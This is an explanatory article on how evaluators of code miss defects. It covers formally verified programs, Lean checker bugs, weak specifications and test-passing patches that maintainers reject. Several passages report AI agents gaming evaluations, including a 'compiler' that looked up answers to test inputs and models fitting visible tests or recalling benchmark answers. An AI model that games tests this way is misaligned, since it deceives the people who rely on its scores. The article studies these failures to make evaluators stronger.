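A compressor proved to restore every file exactly cannot also be proved to make every file shorter. There are 2ⁿ possible files of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty file. At least two files would have the same compressed form, and decompression could restore only one of them. A size guarantee has to be limited to certain kinds of data, so measuring compression on typical files is simpler.

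The round-trip theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip compressed, not to files that another program compressed or an attacker built by hand. To cover those files, the theorem needs a formal description of the format. Senjak (2018) wrote one for DEFLATE, pointed out that the description itself cannot be verified, and therefore tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a standard collection of files.

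By June 2026, the version of the theorem on Lean's website had replaced the one-gibibyte limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses. It guarantees that decompression returns the original data if the data fits within that maximum. A decompressor that ignored the maximum would also satisfy this theorem, but a small malicious file could then expand until it filled the computer's memory.

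### 105 million attempts to break it

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent looked for flaws in lean-zip. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude would give up if it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect invalid memory access. The fuzzers executed the program 105,823,818 times.

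The agent found no memory faults, such as reads past the end of an array, in lean-zip's own code. But it found two other flaws, both of which an attacker can trigger with a 156-byte ZIP archive.

One flaw is in lean-zip's archive parser. A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file it contains, and the parser requests that much memory without checking the number against the archive's real length. If the recorded size is several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and crashes. The standard `unzip` tool checks the size and handles the same archive safely.

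The other is in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. It calculates this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If the archive gives the largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then lets the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space, so the data can overwrite whatever is stored after it. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this flaw.

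The crash resulted from a missing specification, because nobody had stated or proved a theorem about the archive parser. The overflow was a fault in the *trusted base*, which consists of the compiler, runtime, hardware and unproved code that a proof assumes to work. Proving that the parser never requests more bytes than the archive contains would have protected lean-zip from both archives, but other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime. A theorem about the parser's output alone might not have prevented the crash, because Lean's logic treats memory as unlimited.

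The computer scientist John Regehr described the test as finding real problems in formally verified code. Weissenbacher (2026) replied that the problems were in the parser and the runtime, which nobody had verified. The blog post makes the same distinction and compares the result with a 2011 study of C compilers, which found bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler but none in its verified optimization passes.

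Weissenbacher is right that the proved part held, but users run the whole program, and a crash in the parser affects them as much as one in the decompressor. The clean result is also weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because the fuzzers looked for crashes and memory faults, while the main theorem is about getting the right data back. Lean's rules prevent many memory faults even without a round-trip theorem, so the clean result is partly due to the language.

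### When the proof checker is wrong

De Moura argues that a system can learn to pass any fixed set of tests, but "a proof cannot be gamed." This holds only if the specification is right and the proof checker, which is also part of the trusted base, works.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, someone published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. According to an advisory on the security site Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted the proof. Three days later, another user traced the result to a bug in the kernel. The exploit worked at Lean's strictest checking level, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof showed no sign of the problem.

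Using independent checkers is a sensible defense because a bug in one usually makes it disagree with the others. In this case, both accepted a false result. A search that rewards accepted proofs could exploit such a bug like any other loophole in an evaluator.

A problem reported in September 2026 affects proofs about programs more directly. Lean gives each function a logical definition, which proofs use, and compiled code, which the computer runs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a text. When the function was called to extract one byte at an enormously high position, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text.

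Trail of Bits, a security company, combined the two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The trick requires a command that lets a proof rely on compiled code. Lean lists that reliance as an extra axiom, so an evaluator can block the trick by rejecting proofs with unexpected axioms.

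That check would not protect a program that used the faulty function. The program's proof could be valid and rely on no unusual axiom, because it would concern the function's logical definition, but the compiled program could still return the wrong text.

### Thirteen flaws in verified cryptography

Cryspen's libcrux library contains cryptographic code written in Rust, with proofs for many of its core modules. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification missed in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. People wrote libcrux, but a proof about generated code has the same limits.

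Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code. One involved the order in which computers store the bytes of a number. For example, some store 258 as the bytes 1 and 2, and others as 2 and 1. Versions of the code for different processors handled byte order inconsistently, which caused decryption failures in the quantum-resistant part of the messaging app Signal.

The other four were in the specifications and proofs. A specification of multiplication in the ML-DSA signature code was wrong. Proofs about the version for AVX2, a set of fast processor instructions, relied on axioms, and the wrong specification made these proofs unsound. An error in a specification does not by itself make the running program wrong, but it means the proof is no longer a reason to think the program is right. Kobeissi counts all thirteen as vulnerabilities.

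In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (February 2026), Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who co-wrote *KyberSlash*, gives Cryspen's account of its proofs. They cover only the modules listed in the documentation, and show that these modules run without certain errors and compute the right results. Users must still trust the Rust compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. Cryspen does not prove that the compiled code is free of timing leaks.

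Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, disputed this. Kobeissi's paper listed five new vulnerabilities in February, then expanded to thirteen in total by June, including the four in specifications and proofs. Bhargavan's statement therefore does not address the paper's final version.

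The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Bhargavan's team had earlier produced HACL\*, a verified library that Firefox and Linux use. It contains about 135,000 lines of low-level code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. In nine years, the team twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the unverified code.

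Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed considerably in how they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they reran the proofs automatically. Those practices matter to an evaluator too, because a proof of an old version does not cover later changes to the code.

### Specifications that accept the wrong program

Language models now write specifications as well as programs and proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), models received a formal specification and had to write a program and prove that it satisfied the specification. The evaluator rejected known tricks, such as Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Proving has become much easier since then.

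Bursuc and colleagues then inspected five randomly chosen successes from each combination of language and task source. About 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that a model had mistranslated from another language. In roughly a quarter of the sample, then, the proof was valid but the theorem was not the intended one. When a specification was weak enough to allow a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one. The percentages are rough because the sample contained at most 125 programs and gave small sources as much weight as large ones.

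A weak specification can look almost right. Suppose a program must return two numbers with no common factor, but the specification requires only that they are not both even. That specification would accept 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models turn a plain-language problem into a specification. It illustrates the possible mistakes with a search task. The program receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the first position where the number appears, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, the correct output is 1.

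| Mistake in the specification | Example | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts wrong outputs | allows any position that holds 20, such as 3 | a wrong program can pass |
| Rejects correct outputs | does not allow −1 | a correct program fails |
| Rejects valid inputs | does not allow repeated numbers | the proof does not cover those lists |
| Accepts invalid inputs | does not require a sorted list | a correct program may fail on unsorted lists |

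The third mistake is easy to overlook because a proof covers every input the specification permits. If the specification permits no inputs, any program passes.

The benchmark has 581 tasks from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Its tests include inputs that contestants designed to break each other's programs. A specification must accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only cases that a specification should accept, so the tests also need cases that it should reject.

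A model that can solve a problem may still specify it incorrectly. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification, the model could solve 153 in Python. It was also unreliable at reviewing its own work, approving 49 of the 191 incorrect specifications it was asked to check.

Newer methods produce better specifications, though errors remain. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models write Lean specifications for 3,037 programming problems. Each specification pairs a condition meant for proofs with a version that a computer can run on test cases. All the specifications passed their tests and a review by language models, but the team found errors in 31 problems when they tried to prove that the two versions always agree.

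Experts also reviewed 300 of the problems by hand and found errors in 21, or 7%. In nine cases, both versions of the condition contained the same misunderstanding. A proof that the versions agree cannot reveal such an error, so someone has to compare them with the original problem.

### Stronger theorems and running time

Theorems can cover much more than a round trip. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for the Zstandard format, written in Lean. It decodes data with a table of numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol and determines, together with the next few bits of the file, which state follows. Language models proved four properties of every table that the program builds:

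- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the right number of states for its frequency.
- The next state is always a valid entry in the table.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

These properties can help a programmer speed up the decoder. For example, the third lets the program look up the next state without first checking that it exists. The models took about 20 minutes on the proofs. By comparison, the seL4 project, which verified the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

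Even so, the decompressor is ten times slower than the standard Zstandard tool. The author calls it a toy and points out that Lean is a high-level language, so the proofs are probably not the main reason it is slow. But the models had to change the table-building code to make it easier to prove. A search that accepts only proved programs may favor code that is easy to reason about, even if it is slower.

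AuxSpec's test inputs were also too small to show whether a program was slow or never finished, so Wang, Yuan and colleagues had a language model check for both problems. The model rejected 19.6% of the programs that had passed every test.

A theorem can also limit the amount of work a program does, but only if the programmer includes that work in the specification. For example, a sorting function can return the number of comparisons it made along with the sorted list, and the specification can require that this number never exceed *n* log₂ *n* for a list of *n* items. Merge sort satisfies this requirement, but insertion sort makes 190 comparisons on a reversed list of 20 numbers, where the limit is 86.

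## Test-passing patches that project maintainers would not merge

A theorem or a test can cover any property that someone can define precisely, but whether a change belongs in a particular project is much harder to define. Code in a large project may stay there for years, and other people have to read it, change it and build on it. Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into an open-source project, therefore consider more than whether a change works.

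SWE-bench Verified, the best-known evaluator for AI-written code changes, does not measure whether maintainers would merge them. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task begins with an issue, such as a bug report, that a developer once resolved with a pull request (a proposed change that maintainers review and merge). An AI agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of edits) without seeing the tests. The patch must pass tests that failed before the developer's fix, as well as tests that already passed, which check that it has not broken anything else. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, and chose the 500 from those in which none of three reviewers had found a serious problem.

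### Four maintainers review 296 patches

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, published a study of whether maintainers would merge test-passing patches. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by GPT-5 and four Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

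The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' merge rates by it. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 30 of them. Dividing the 30% merge rate by 0.68 raises it to 44%. The test score stays at 60% because every human patch passes the tests, so the adjustment shrinks the gap from 30 percentage points to 16.

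On average across the five models, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 points below the test score and the raw rate 34.9 points below. Together, these figures imply that maintainers would have merged about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 15 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

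METR also estimated the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate was about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes if the maintainers had to approve the patch. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length.

### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections of test-passing patches by their main reason:

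- **Core functionality:** the patch does not solve the problem in the issue.
- **Other code:** the patch solves the problem but breaks something else.
- **Code quality:** the patch has bad style or ignores the project's standards.

Some rejections had no recorded reason, and the mix of recorded reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing patches did not solve the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's patches had poor code quality as their only fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

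More tests could catch many failures of the first two kinds, because they affect what the program does. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django. The issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, using an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables must be text, so the developer's fix converts the password first:

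```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # the developer's fix
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # an AI agent's patch
```

The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so both lines passed. If the password is the number 12345, the second line causes an error. Yu and colleagues found that 25 patches with this flaw had passed.

The team looked for gaps in the existing tests in two ways. First, a language model wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then a model wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and the team added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%.

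The maintainers in METR's study rejected about 60% of the test-passing AI patches, or roughly 40% after adjusting for the human baseline. The two studies covered different agents and projects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many patches would pass stronger tests and still not be merged.

### A warning split between two streams

Code quality is harder to test because a patch can behave correctly and still cause trouble later. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe such a patch in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, and their benchmark measures whether a patch is good enough to merge. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain.

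One task, for a C++ project, is to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in the code. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled them like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr     << "second line\n";
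```

`std::cerr` writes to standard error, so both lines end up in the same place. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through one call to `LOG_WARNING()`. If someone later changes that function to write to a file, the maintainer's version will send the whole warning there, but Claude's will leave the second line on the screen.

The two versions currently produce identical output, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. A test could redirect `LOG_WARNING()` and check whether the second line is redirected too, but its author would have to anticipate that particular change. FrontierCode treats this requirement as a blocker, so a patch that fails it scores zero. The program works, but the task was to route warnings through one function, and the patch does so only in part.

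Other criteria are whether a patch reuses existing project code, leaves unrelated files alone, and includes useful tests. The benchmark checks some of these mechanically. For example, it runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there could not have detected the bug.

### How far the result carries over to newer agents

METR's study covers models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, all run through the same agent software. Human contributors routinely revise their patches after feedback, but each agent had only one attempt. This probably makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use, where a maintainer who dislikes a patch's style can ask for changes. The maintainers may also have recognized some human patches as ones already in the project, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap.

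METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than merge rates, by 9.6 points a year. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was well within the margin of error. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, expects rapid progress to close gaps of this size soon.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) comes closest to a repeat with 2026 models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores are not merge rates, because a patch that clears every blocker earns partial credit based on how many of the other criteria it meets. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. If an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

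The scores depend heavily on how strict the criteria are. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark. FrontierCode 2.0's criteria may be stricter than those maintainers apply in practice, because in 80% of tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. The benchmark's results show that current models still miss requirements that experienced developers consider important, but can't show whether METR's 24-point gap has narrowed.

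Merge decisions in real projects also depend on who wrote the patch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that, once automated checks had passed, 79.5% were likely to accept added tests without further explanation if a human wrote them, compared with 61.5% if an AI did. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most of the pull requests they marked as AI "slop" without a comment or review. Some maintainers cited an incorrect fix or a lack of verification, and others objected to AI contributions in general. METR reduced this problem by not telling maintainers who wrote each patch, so its merge rates measure the code better than acceptance rates from real projects would.

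### Tests that reject valid patches

SWE-bench Verified's tests can also reject correct patches. A developer usually writes the tests in a pull request to check one particular fix, and another fix may solve the problem in a different way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

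In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required patches to match details of the original solution. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, take account of type hints. The developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails before the tests start.

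In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description left out. One pull request fixed three problems in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

Such tests favor models that have already learned the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. Some had overly strict tests, and others had tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

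*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and every public task in SWE-Bench Pro for overly strict tests. Two language models read each issue and its tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models flagged 23% of the Verified tasks and 35% of the Pro tasks as having tests that some of these fixes would fail. A model then loosened the tests in the flagged Verified tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61% passed.

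Passing a looser test does not prove that a patch is correct. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed the loosened versions too. Some of the 61% may therefore be incorrect patches that passed only because the test was easier.

METR found far fewer valid patches among the failures than OpenAI's audit did. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit concentrated on tasks that a strong model often failed. The standards also differ, because a maintainer might refuse a patch that solves the problem in an issue.

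### Why the two errors need different repairs

Adding a test to a suite can only reduce the number of patches it accepts, while loosening a test can only increase it. More tests would catch the unconverted Django password, but they could not make the suite accept a correct patch that it rejects for lacking a function called `get_annotation`.

The two errors also require different evidence. One wrong patch that passes proves that a test suite is too weak and shows the designer what a new test should catch. A failing patch does not by itself prove that the suite is too strict, as Aggarwal and Hu point out, because the patch may be wrong. Someone has to compare it with an issue written in everyday language and decide whether the test requires more than the issue does.

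Strengthening a test can make it reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues inspected their strengthened tests and found 53 tasks in which the new tests were tied to the behavior of the original fix. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Even their password example is debatable, because the issue, as they summarize it, does not mention non-text passwords. Loosening a test can let wrong patches pass, so the designer should also check that the new version still rejects patches known to be wrong.

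Stating a strict test's requirements in the task description can also make the test fair. Telling the agent to name its function `get_annotation` would be enough for the pyreverse task. SWE-Bench Pro already gives agents lists of requirements and interfaces, but Aggarwal and Hu still flagged more than a third of its tasks. Long lists also mean the agent doesn't have to work out what the project needs, which maintainers expect contributors to do.

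FrontierCode keeps its descriptions short and, for complex tasks, has a language model adapt the tests to the names and wording the agent chose. This lets the evaluator run strict tests on many different solutions. But the model has to distinguish harmless differences from real faults. If it adapts a test to fit a fault, a faulty patch passes.

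## What the cases share, and how an evaluator can be widened

In each of the eight cases, a program or design passed the checks in use while a property that mattered went unmeasured.

| Case | Scored or checked | Defect | Kind of property | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | outputs on ordinary inputs | an attacker's input gets through | every input | attack tests on the same program |
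| Cryptographic code | outputs | running time depends on a secret | two runs; surroundings (compiler, processor) | secret-tracking on the compiled program |
| Matrix multiplication | exact algebra, number of products | rounding errors grow | every input; growth | growth factor, badly scaled test matrices |
| GPU kernels | closeness to a reference, speed | wrong numbers for some shapes or values | every input | awkward shapes, shifted values, a tolerance for each number |
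| Slow programs | outputs on small inputs | time or memory grows too fast | growth | scaling test with hard inputs |
| Circuits | simulated outputs, or a score on one chip | leftover secrets, failure at other temperatures | every input; surroundings (hardware) | security testbench, several chips and temperatures |
| Proved programs | a theorem | crash or memory fault outside the theorem | every input; surroundings (trusted base) | fuzzing the whole program, review of the theorem |
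| Patches | the project's tests | maintainers would not merge the change | surroundings (the project) | review by maintainers |

The table includes four of the five kinds of property, leaving out only those that can be checked with a single ordinary run. Most evaluators run the artifact anyway, so they rarely miss a crash on a typical input.

The cases differ most in what the evaluator lacked. For some GPU kernels and slow programs, it lacked inputs that would expose the fault. The usual comparison rejects the faulty softmax kernel when tested on a row that doesn't fill its last block, and an ordinary clock exposes a quadratic loop when the list is long enough. More inputs would not help with the early-exit tag comparison, because its output is right for every pair of tags. That function needs an oracle based on timing and a model of what an attacker can observe. Similarly, someone needed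 to decide which chips and temperatures the evolved circuit had to work with. A project's maintainers have to decide whether it should accept a patch.

A computer can supply extra inputs by the million. For everything else, someone first has to decide what counts as a failure.

### Methods for finding missed failures

Property-based testing replaces a list of expected outputs with a rule. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe it as checking the following statement on a sample of inputs:

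for every input *x*, if pre(*x*) is true, then *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true.

Here *f* is the program, pre(*x*) defines which inputs are valid, and *P* is the property. A generator draws valid inputs and an oracle evaluates *P* on each result. When a test fails, the testing library looks for a smaller input that still fails, which makes the fault easier to find. The method suits properties that must hold for every input, though it tests only a sample of inputs.

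Fuzzing usually needs no rule for what the output should be, because it counts only crashes and hangs as failures. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL++ keep any input that reaches new code and alter it, so they can reach parts of a program that random inputs are unlikely to reach.

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault, so nobody has to know the right answer. Csmith, a generator of random C programs, is often used this way. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 bugs that Csmith had exposed in existing compilers. Claude's C compiler scored high on ordinary test suites but mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs. Regehr (2026), whose research group produced Csmith, then ran a related tool on the compiler and had an AI agent fix 11 bugs. After that, about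 200,000 random programs from each tool exposed no more bugs, at least within the subset of C that the tools generate.

Two implementations can also share a fault. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had AI agents write new versions of ten Linux utilities. The new and existing versions of the search tool `grep` both hang on patterns with many plus signs in a row because they use the same GNU library, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. With 27 plus signs, the search can need more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

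A metamorphic test compares two runs of one program whose inputs differ in a known way. For example, adding 10,000 to every number in a list leaves its variance unchanged. This test needs no reference program, and a kernel that uses the faster variance formula would probably fail it. The same kind of test applies to constant time, since changing the secret should leave the trace unchanged. Metamorphic tests therefore suit properties defined over two runs, and they also help check functional correctness when no one knows the expected output.

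Mutation testing checks an evaluator by putting deliberate faults into a correct program and counting how many the evaluator rejects, much as Sarkar did with nine GPU kernels. The faults need not affect the output. If a designer makes one copy of a program slower, another insecure and a third wasteful of memory, and all three get the same score as the original, the evaluator is not scoring speed, security or memory use.

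Static analysis suits faults with a known pattern, such as a division on secret data. Proof suits properties that must hold for every input, and it can establish properties that compare two runs and limits on running time. None of these methods covers an artifact's environment unless the tester recreates it, for example by running the compiled program on the intended chip.

### AI agents as testers

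An AI agent can combine these methods by reading the code and documentation, proposing ways the program might fail, writing inputs to test for them, and examining the results. Naziri and colleagues used such an agent on ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that others had made after the model's knowledge cutoff. Of the other 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a response.

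Most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results, which a fuzzer that detects crashes would miss. On the compilers GCC and Clang, the agent found 4 crashes, while two specialized fuzzers found 23 and 4, with no overlap. So the agent is useful alongside a fuzzer but a poor replacement for one.

Agents have also found faults that official test suites missed. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, studied 20,375 human-written programs that the programming-contest site AtCoder had accepted. For each problem, an agent wrote tests from the description and one correct solution, without seeing the programs to be tested. Codex, running GPT-5.4, exposed faults in 589 of the accepted programs. Five agents together exposed faults in 906, although none did so in more than 597 alone, so different agents found different faults. The official tests still caught more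 of the known faulty programs than any one agent's tests did.

Those 589 remained after several rounds of checking. Codex's tests had produced 729 reproducible failures that the official tests missed. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 because the expected output was probably wrong and 15 because the difference was only rounding. Across all five agents, they also dropped 1,094 programs because every input that broke them violated the problem's rules. Without an independent check on the tests, an evaluator would have rejected many correct programs.

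The Linux utilities provide more direct evidence about generated code. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them from their manuals, and other agents audited the results for missing features and security flaws. The auditors found faults including reads outside the permitted memory in the text viewer `less`, an infinite loop in the command shell `dash`, and a flaw in the file-transfer program `tnftp` that let a malicious server send control codes to the user's terminal. After repairs, fuzzing found 5 failures in the ten generated programs and 19 in the existing versions.

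Fuzzing can also favor an incomplete program. The existing `dash` crashed on an unusual nested command, while the generated one reported a syntax error instead because it doesn't support that construct.

The clearest failure was the agents' version of `make`, a tool that builds software from source code. It passed every agent-written test and more than 20 rounds of audit, yet could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found this by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it. Repairs took about another week. The agents had derived both the program and its tests from the same manual, so a feature they overlooked could be missing from both. The builds checked the program without relying on the agents' reading of the manual.

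Audits also raised false alarms. In `grep`, one auditor misread the rule for an option that limits the number of matches, and another agent changed code that was already correct. The mistake was caught and reversed in the next audit. Auditing also gets harder as the code around a bug grows. *WitnessGym* (2026), which plants bugs in real projects, found that agents struggle more to construct an input that reveals a bug in larger code.

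### Google's three tiers

Google Cloud's guidance for AlphaEvolve customers arranges an evaluator in three tiers. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* gives their contents:

1. **Validation** checks that the program compiles and that policy allows it to run. This tier includes static analysis, code-quality rules, information-security review and checks on outside software components.
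2. **Verification** runs unit and functional tests and checks that the solution respects its constraints.
3. **Evaluation** measures the objective, such as speed or cost.

According to Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, a program that fails validation gets a huge penalty and skips the other two tiers. This saves computing time and keeps unsafe code from running.

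Security review therefore comes before the program's main code runs. A static scanner in this tier could flag a forbidden library or a password written into the source. It could not time the program, and it might miss a file-path check that looks reasonable but lets an attacker through. The guidance doesn't list security tests under verification or evaluation, so a customer who wants attack tests or timing tests has to add them there. The review must also be automatic, because AlphaEvolve requires a score for every candidate without human intervention.

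Maintainers can't inspect thousands of patches during a search either. For subjective qualities, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* proposes having an expert pick the better output from each of many pairs, then scoring outputs with a statistical model fitted to those choices. The page advises against using a language model's grades directly, because they are slow, noisy and easy to exploit. A fitted model gives consistent scores, but a search may still find outputs that score well but the expert would dislike.

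### Gate, score or held-back check

Once an evaluator can measure a property, its designer has to decide how to use the measurement. A pass/fail gate suits a property with a clear minimum. For example, a signing routine that leaks its key is useless however fast it runs. A term in the score suits a property that users would trade against others, such as memory against speed. The designer can also keep a check out of both the generator's prompts and the choice of parents, and use it to test how far the score can be trusted.

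Google's pages seem to give conflicting advice on correctness. One recommends a hard gate, and another recommends partial credit, so that a program passing four of five tests ranks above one passing none. Simply adding the share of tests passed to the speedup would be dangerous, because a wrong program could outrank a correct one. A wrong program with a speedup of 2 and four passes out of five would get 2.8, while a correct one with a speedup of 1.5 would get 2.5.

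A large penalty satisfies both recommendations. If the score is the speedup minus 10,000 times the share of tests failed, the wrong program gets −1,998 and a similar program that fails two tests gets −3,998. The search can still favor the better of the two, but neither can beat a correct program. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea in an open-source system like AlphaEvolve. Unusable edits score −0.4 and invalid solutions −0.1, while valid solutions score zero or more.

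Partial credit for security needs more caution. A program that blocks four attacks out of five is a better starting point for the next round, but it is still insecure because an attacker can use the fifth.

### How a score can rise without the property

A search can raise a score without improving anything, even if the generator does not cheat. Suppose the search tries 1,000 programs that all run equally fast, and random timing error has a standard deviation of about 1%. The program with the fastest measured time will appear, on average, about 3.2% faster than it is. The search keeps that program because of a lucky measurement, and timing it again would usually remove most of the apparent gain.

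A generator can also fit the particular tests it sees. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. The largest gap in pass rates was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for tasks above 25,000 lines. More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap.

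One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the test inputs in a table. That was plainly an exploit, but the benchmark goes too far in labeling every gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking". As *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not enough to establish reward hacking. Features that work separately may fail together because of an honest mistake.

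Quality scores have the same weakness. Kadam tested a loop in which models repeatedly fix whatever a static analyzer flags. Compared with generating several programs and picking the best, the loop did better only on the analyzer's own count of issues. A separate judge rated the loop's code lower for every model tested. The loop also reduced correctness by up to 10 percentage points on one older benchmark, but no such loss appeared on contest problems newer than the models' training data.

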